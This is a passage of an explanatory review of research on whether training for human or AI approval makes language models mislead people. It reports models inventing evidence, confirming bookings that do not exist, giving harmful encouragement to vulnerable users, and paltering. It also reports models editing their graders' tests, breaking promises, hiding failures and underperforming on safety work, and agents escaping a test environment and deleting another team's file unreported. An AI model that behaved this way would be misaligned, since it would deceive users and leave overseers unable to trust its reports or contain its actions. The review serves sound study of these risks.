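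Experiments with people can test the theory more directly when answers are either right or wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and raters are always certain of their verdicts, then E⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but judged right, and E⁻ is the share that are right but judged wrong. If training raises approval without making more answers right, raters must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Only an increase in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judge right, would show that the model had become better at misleading them.

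## Experiments on whether trained models mislead people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can make a model mislead people when nobody intends it to. Most earlier experiments on misleading AI had prompted a model to deceive or rewarded it for doing so. Wen and colleagues measured how often human evaluators accepted wrong answers as correct (the false positive rate) before and after the model was trained with RLHF. Their study is the most direct test with human evaluators, but a later review of the code cast doubt on its reading-comprehension half.

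### Reading questions and programming problems

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), along with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset in which several people had determined the right answers without a time limit. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer to each question and the most tempting wrong one. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

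The researchers started with two models of about 7 billion parameters each and trained them further with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, fairly close to the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

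Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which model had produced the work, and both earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who just agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than most people.

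| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the general reward it stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. The false positive rates cover only questions that both the starting and the trained model got wrong, so they didn't rise just because the trained model failed on different questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

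The modest rise in approval there understates how much evaluators' errors increased. Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one both raise the error rate, but the first raises approval and the second lowers it. If correctness stayed the same, the 6.0-point rise in approval and 15.6-point rise in errors mean that evaluators accepted wrong answers in another 10.8% of cases and rejected right ones in another 4.8%. By the same calculation, wrong programs account for almost all of the 14-point rise in approval for programming. In all three set-ups, the answers looked better and evaluators overvalued them more, which fits the definition of deceptive inflation.

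Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. The programming result comes from only ten people, though, and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose far less. So PPO alone doesn't make errors more convincing, and the flawed rewards must have contributed.

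### How wrong answers won approval

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but did it more convincingly after training. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of those figures. The model's arguments before training were often easier to dismiss. For example, one began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B.

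On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own simple tests, and training had taught the model to pass tests like these. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

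Such errors may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. But it did little better than chance on this model, possibly because the model had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

### The missing passages

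Three researchers who had hoped to build on this work re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward. Their trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Looking for the cause, they found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages as too short to settle the question.

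For most questions, then, the policy could only guess. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could judge an argument by little except how convincing it sounded. Any increase in the policy's reward therefore had to come almost entirely from more convincing arguments rather than more accurate answers.

The critics then fixed the set-up by giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, because the older model can't process texts that long. They also had the policy do some reasoning before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%.

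In another run, the critics used the new model and instructions but kept the old shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text wasn't enough to produce that pattern, and the critics didn't establish whether the new model or the new instructions had removed it. They concluded that the original result is fragile, but they count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. If reward rises while accuracy stays flat, the policy still gets more approval for work that is no better, which is close to what Wen and colleagues observed in people.

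The critics recruited no human evaluators, so they don't know whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes were more or less convincing than before. They didn't repair the experiment with the task-specific reward, although it had the same problem, and they didn't retrain the programming model. In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics doubted that these limits explained most of the programming result.

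### The reply, and what survives

The original team replied that they had designed the rewards to be flawed because they wanted weak supervision. They had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded a model to deceive people, so they still considered the deception unintended. A task-specific reward model without the passage was meant to imitate a real evaluator, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

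The reply is convincing about intentions but less so about realism. The task-specific reward was based on human verdicts from an earlier study of debate. Like the reward model, the judges in that study lacked the full text, but they had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. The people who judged the final answers had the passage. The reward model had less information than either group, which made it a worse judge than the people it stood in for.

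The critics also complained that the paper never mentioned the missing passage. An appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy was given part of it. Readers could therefore hardly have spotted the problem.

The critics did not dispute the results from human evaluators, which still stand. Paid evaluators who were trying to catch wrong answers accepted more of them from these models. The reading experiments show that this can happen when the reward is assigned without access to the relevant facts. They don't show that RLHF usually has this effect, because a model that can earn reward by answering correctly may learn to do that instead.

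A more accurate model could still make errors that are harder to catch. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did with the general reward. Accepted wrong answers would fall slightly, from 23% to 21% of all answers, but people would be much more likely to accept any given wrong answer. Only a repaired experiment with human evaluators could show whether this happens.

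The programming result is more credible, since nobody has shown that its flaws matter much. However, its reward was based on two fixed tests rather than a model of human ratings. It is good evidence that training against shallow checks produces work that passes shallow checks by people, but weaker evidence about RLHF as developers practise it.

### Simulated users and false confirmations

Users' ratings may be easier to exploit than those of paid evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and predicted their ratings. The training method, KTO, learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need the paired comparisons that RLHF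 uses. After each round of training, the new model talked to more simulated users and was trained again on their ratings.

In one scenario, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Over several rounds, the model stopped mentioning it and began confirming bookings that didn't exist. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

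The model also learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users said they were tempted, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering, and to agree with extreme political views. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward it. It's more informative that safety training stopped preventing this behaviour within a few rounds, and that similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

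Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when those users weren't described as gullible.

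A made-up scoring scheme shows why training would lead to this strategy. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for responsible advice, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone responsible advice earns 0.96 on average, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers earns 1. This average is only 0.04 higher than for responsible advice, but the score rises by 2 points in every conversation with a vulnerable user, and those are the conversations in which training changes the model's behaviour.

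Targeted harm is also easy to miss. If 2% of users are exploitable, someone who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none with an exploitable user. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, even when all users were exploitable. When 2% were exploitable, the scores did not change at all.

The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed established safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped claiming false success and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

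The users in this study were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small exploitable minority is enough to produce the behaviour. But the simulated users came with written profiles, and real conversations may contain fainter clues about who is vulnerable. A model trained on paid raters' judgments usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. The critics who re-examined the reading experiment, including one of this study's lead authors, accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

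### When claims stop following the facts

Training could cause a model to make false statements by damaging its knowledge or by changing what it outputs despite that knowledge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

They used simulated shopping conversations in which the customer sees only the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The chatbot's notes on the cheapest product either confirmed that it had the feature, confirmed that it didn't, or left this unclear. The table shows how often two small models claimed that the product had the feature.

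| Chatbot's information | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Liang and colleagues count a positive claim as deceptive in both of the lower rows. The bottom row is the clearer evidence because the notes rule the feature out, so the claim contradicts information the model has just received. When the facts are unknown, a confident claim is unsupported but might be true.

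The researchers also asked the models a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability of each answer as a measure of belief. After training, the models' claims depended much less on this measure. The models had become less likely to report the facts, but not much more confused about them.

The models in *RLHS* were trained for immediate user satisfaction, and more than 80% of their responses got the top satisfaction rating. Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression, by 57.8% in the shopping test. A chatbot can palter by truthfully listing a product's good features and not mentioning the missing one. After training, paltering did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices as before.

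The effect was much weaker on other tests. Paltering rose by 7.9% on a broader test of 100 kinds of assistant and by 4.1% on political questions. The much larger shopping figures describe models tested on the kind of task they had trained for. An AI judge, o3-mini, classified the responses and matched the majority verdict of human annotators 70–90% of the time. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so the counts of vague or empty language are less certain than those of plain false claims.

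### Conversations that became more truthful

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, found a more mixed pattern. They had language models play a seller arranging a house viewing, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and a negotiator dividing up items. Another model played the listener. Their main measure, belief misalignment, is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before it. On 60 conversations, it had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deceptiveness, higher than four other measures.

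The next table compares Meta's Llama-3.1 models before and after the company's post-training.

| Task | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Negotiation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Post-training made the sellers more misleading, especially with the larger model, but made the nutritionists and charity workers less so. Abdulhai and colleagues write that negotiation often got worse too, but their figures show an improvement for the smaller model and no change for the larger. They suggest that deception rises when it helps with the task. A seller can gain by hiding a poor house's faults, whereas a nutritionist can usually persuade a patient with the facts.

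The increase among sellers may partly reflect skill, since a model that has only learned to predict text is not very good at playing a salesperson. Meta's post-training also involved more than RLHF, and the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other training. The study is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF does, but it counts against the idea that post-training makes models more misleading in general.

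The choice of reward can reverse the effect. When the researchers trained the 8B model to avoid giving house buyers false beliefs, its score fell to 0.11, 77.6% below that of Meta's post-trained version. Its average task success also fell, from 0.52 before this training to 0.40.

### Related experiments from 2026

The closest experiments from 2026 test parts of the explanation, but they use AI listeners and judges, so they don't settle the dispute over the human results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade an AI juror, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction.

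With a juror who started out sceptical, the number of invented facts rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more when Wei and colleagues tested them on the house-viewing and nutrition tasks from the dialogue study, without training them on those tasks. Post-training had made Llama more truthful about nutrition, so the subject doesn't protect a model from learning to mislead, and the training reward seems to matter more. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, also went with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't favour them over dishonest ones.

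The researchers also asked the models whether their own invented facts were true. Later versions were worse at recognising inventions, even in a neutral setting outside the trial, so some of the inventions were probably errors that the models did not recognise. In the shopping study, by contrast, the models' beliefs stayed closer to the facts than their claims did. Training for persuasion can apparently make a model less able to recognise the facts as well as less willing to report them.

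*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The experiment bears on the dispute over missing passages because the judge read the whole problem and the model's written solution. Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73% and then fell, while reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to whether the answers were right.

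Training can therefore exploit a judge's weaknesses even when the judge sees the whole question, if the judge can't reliably tell good work from bad. Accuracy did improve at first, and a developer with known correct answers could have stopped training when it peaked. But developers most need a judge for tasks where no such answers exist.

Making the judge stricter can lead models to withhold correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models trained against AI judges at their default settings learned 7–19 wrong answers that the judges rewarded per 100 training questions. A much stricter setting cut that to about one, but the models then withheld answers they could have given correctly on 20–44 of every 100 new questions.

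### People, simulated raters and real products

These experiments differ in what they rewarded and in how they measured the result.

| Study | What training rewarded | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted human approval, or two easy program tests | People's verdicts, compared with known answers |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Mostly an AI judge |
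| Liang and colleagues | Immediate user satisfaction | An AI judge, compared with product facts |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Several kinds of post-training by Meta | An AI listener's beliefs, compared with the facts |
| Wei and colleagues | Change in an AI juror's belief | An AI auditor's count of invented facts |
| Kenton and colleagues | An AI judge's verdict | Known correct answers |

Only the first of these studies measured whether training makes people accept more wrong answers. Simulated raters let researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the share of exploitable users, and test harmful advice without harming anyone. But an experiment in which simulated users reward a false booking confirmation can only show how that reward changes the chatbot, not how many real customers would give it or how they would rate the chatbot after arriving at the airport without a ticket.

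Two experiments show that people's approval of AI answers can rise for reasons other than accuracy, though neither tested the effect of RLHF. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for either a right or a wrong answer in conversation. They could persuade people of false answers, and the researchers found no overall advantage for true ones. Assistants that had been helpful before were more persuasive. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more AI answers as correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

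Evidence from real products comes from real users, but the correct answers to their questions are often unknown. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, then randomly assigning users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Users left more Love reactions when training gave more weight to predicted ones. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because warm goodbyes tend to attract them.

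This shows that training on approval can distort a deployed product, as the GPT-4o update also suggests. It doesn't show that users came to believe anything false, because nobody checked their beliefs against the facts. A developer could test this with models it already has by collecting questions that a model gets wrong both before and after RLHF, then asking people to judge the answers without telling them which version wrote each one.

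## How the risk changes as models become more capable

The models that misled human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment were small, and people now use far stronger ones. A common argument is that the problem will grow as models improve. A stronger model can find more ways to win approval, including some that don't involve doing the task well, while the people who judge its work don't gain time or skill at the same rate. A model may also learn enough about its training to predict what its grader rewards, and produce that instead of what its developers intended.

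Each of these claims has some support, but nearly all of it comes from studies of automatic graders, such as program tests, reward models and AI judges. A policy that finds a flaw in an automatic grader can exploit it thousands of times, whereas human raters vary and may become suspicious. In RLHF, the reward model learns from human raters, so the policy can exploit both the mistakes the reward model copied from them and the reward model's own.

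Strong models have found elaborate ways around automatic graders that a much weaker model could not have managed, whatever its training rewarded. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode, using various methods to steal the grading rubric. On another test, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

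Raters with a fixed amount of time can check a smaller share of a longer output. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students had ten minutes to judge each program. If a program grows from 100 lines to 10,000 and the reviewer still has ten minutes, the share they can read falls by a factor of 100.

A model's skill is harder to study, so some researchers use a weak model in place of the human supervisor. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained a weak model on a third of a set of human preferences, had it label another third, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They used the remaining human judgments to look for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak one was unsure. These were more common when the strong model's confidence varied widely. Osooli and colleagues call this "blind-spot deception", but their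 measure counts confident mistakes, and no person was misled.

### Reward overoptimisation

Training can exploit a reward model even if the policy has no representation of a grader. Early in training, the reward model's predicted score and the true quality of the answers rise together. If training continues, the predicted score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

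Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true score.

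They described the policy's distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting model's true score is zero, the score after reinforcement learning was close to:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). When d reaches about 2.7 times that value, the policy is no better than the starting model. The table uses made-up constants, with a = 1 throughout.

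| Distance from the starting model, d | 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score, b = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.00 | −1.51 |
| True score, b = 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.48 | 0.79 |

A larger reward model lowered b and barely changed a, so moving from the upper row to the lower one resembles switching to a larger reward model. The peak is higher and comes later, but it does not disappear. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

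Gao and colleagues also sampled many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. The true score then followed a slightly different formula, d · (a − b · d). They chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall, because under simple assumptions it makes the true score rise more slowly than the predicted score but never reverses the rise.

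In their experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given distance the true score was about the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Policy size mattered less than one would expect from the capability argument. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But their true scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between predicted and true scores was almost the same. This is evidence, though from only two sizes, against the idea that a stronger policy automatically exploits a grader more. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and cautioned that the formula might fail for models that can.

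Later tests have found overoptimisation in other settings. Using GPT-4's judgments as the true score, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length, so a stronger model may raise its score in less obvious ways. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with maths problems shows the same pattern in a much more capable model.

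None of these experiments used human raters, and in the 2022 study the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The formula therefore describes how far a reward model departs from the raters it imitates, but leaves out any errors the raters themselves make. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

### Models that predict their graders

Unlike a model that has only picked up habits that score well, a model that represents its grader could change its behaviour without more training if it received information that the grader's standards had changed. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. It is hard to tell apart from a model that does what its developers want, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

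In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated following the grader from following users by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes training two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while users favour ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader favours, the model is following the grader over the users.

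Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model might infer that users want the same thing. The documents also never show an AI following anyone's preference, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers checked the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

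Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more strongly when it conflicted with someone else's. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

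Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

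The gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

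Training on tasks that allow cheating also made models shift further towards the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, a safety research group, supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests that graded their code. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

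This is good evidence that reinforcement learning with automatic graders can produce reward-seeking, but the trend over training comes from a single run. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents many times to get reliable results. They warn that a failure on a new model could mean either that it isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't work.

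The paper also cites signs of grader awareness in commercial models. Anthropic found internal signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

The grader was automatic in all these cases. Friedl and colleagues' proof about the engineer's verdicts implies that a model could learn to predict a person's mistakes in the same way. Nobody has yet given a model contrasting beliefs about what human raters reward and measured whether it acts on them.

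### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training a model on a wider range of tasks, the usual remedy when it has learned the wrong lesson, may encourage it to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

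Suppose, as a made-up example, that each round of training doubles the odds of every strategy that scores well in that round. At the start, a trick suited to one kind of task is 100 times as common as reward-seeking. After ten rounds on that kind of task, both have doubled ten times, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the ten rounds are instead spread over ten kinds of task, each with its own equally common trick, each trick doubles once while reward-seeking doubles ten times. Reward-seeking then ends up about five times as common as any one trick.

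An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis, that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency would multiply the variety it needs by about the same factor.

But honestly trying to do the task also works in many environments. In the example above, an honest strategy that scores well on all ten kinds of task also doubles ten times, so variety gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where a grader rewards something the developers didn't want. If the honest strategy fails to score on one of the ten kinds of task because of such a grader, reward-seeking gains a factor of two over it. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, it is far from certain that training will produce reward-seekers, partly because a model with the intended motives can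 score nearly as well.

The share of training that contains such flaws therefore matters. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games with built-in loopholes, which the models often learned to exploit without being told to. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a large model on many real training environments that were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and InternetUA reports that the habit generalised to more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic regards this as a plausible picture of what its normal training might produce without its efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

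### Reasons the risk might not rise

A more capable model has less to gain from hiding its failures because it fails less often. Suppose a model can do a task properly 40% of the time and can pass off 60% of its failures as successes. Its approval rate is 40% if it reports its failures and 76% if it hides them, a gain of 36 percentage points. A stronger model might succeed 95% of the time and pass off 80% of its failures. It is better at misleading its grader, but hiding its failures raises its approval rate by only 4 points, from 95% to 99%.

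But people will also give the stronger model harder tasks. On a task where it succeeds 40% of the time, hiding failures would raise its approval rate from 40% to 88%. The incentive to mislead may therefore shrink on everyday tasks and become concentrated in the hardest ones, where people are least able to check the answers.

Graders also improve. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, collecting fresh feedback partway through training delays overoptimisation. With b = 0.5 in the earlier table, splitting the training to d = 5 into two equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the true score from 0.98 to 2.71. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in both rounds, and the researchers did not test it. Fresh feedback also wouldn't help with flaws that raters miss in both rounds.

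AI judges can catch much of the cheating that simple tests miss. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a programming environment in which agents could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection little. Ambiguous cases are harder to judge, and a stronger model may produce more of them.

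The best evidence against a simple rise with capability comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

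| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models and cheated least on the benchmark. Several open models, which generally trail the best closed ones, were among those that cheated most. The differences between companies suggest that how a developer trains its models matters at least as much as how capable they are. But the benchmark can't isolate the effect of capability, because the companies with the strongest models may also work hardest to prevent cheating.

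Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates among 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%, whereas METR recorded a rate of 80% for Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

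A low rate is also ambiguous because models may recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise tests of reward-seeking and choose the answer they thought was expected. A model that predicted its graders well would behave best when it suspected it was being tested for cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data, which makes memorised answers less likely, but a model could still recognise the test.

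A model's undisclosed poor work isn't always an attempt to win reward. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

### Human errors across model generations

No published study appears to have measured how people's false positive rate changes from one generation of models to the next. Wen and colleagues measured the rate only before and after training, for models of one size. The cheating benchmarks record what agents do, but not whether a person would accept the result. A direct test would give people the same time and pay to judge wrong answers that several generations of models gave to the same questions. This would be difficult because the strongest models now correctly answer most questions with known answers.

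Such a study would also need to report accuracy, because a newer model's errors can be harder to catch but so rare that people accept fewer of them overall. Whether users are then better off depends on what they use the model for. Suppose accepted errors fall from 3% of all answers to 1.6%, but people trust the newer model with decisions where a mistake does ten times as much harm. The expected harm from accepted errors would then rise to more than five times what it was.

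## Helping evaluators judge and replacing their approval

If raters accept too many wrong answers, a developer can help them judge better or can rely less on their approval. The simplest way to help is to provide a critique, in which a second model points out what seems wrong with the first model's answer. Raters read both before deciding.

### Critiques written by AI

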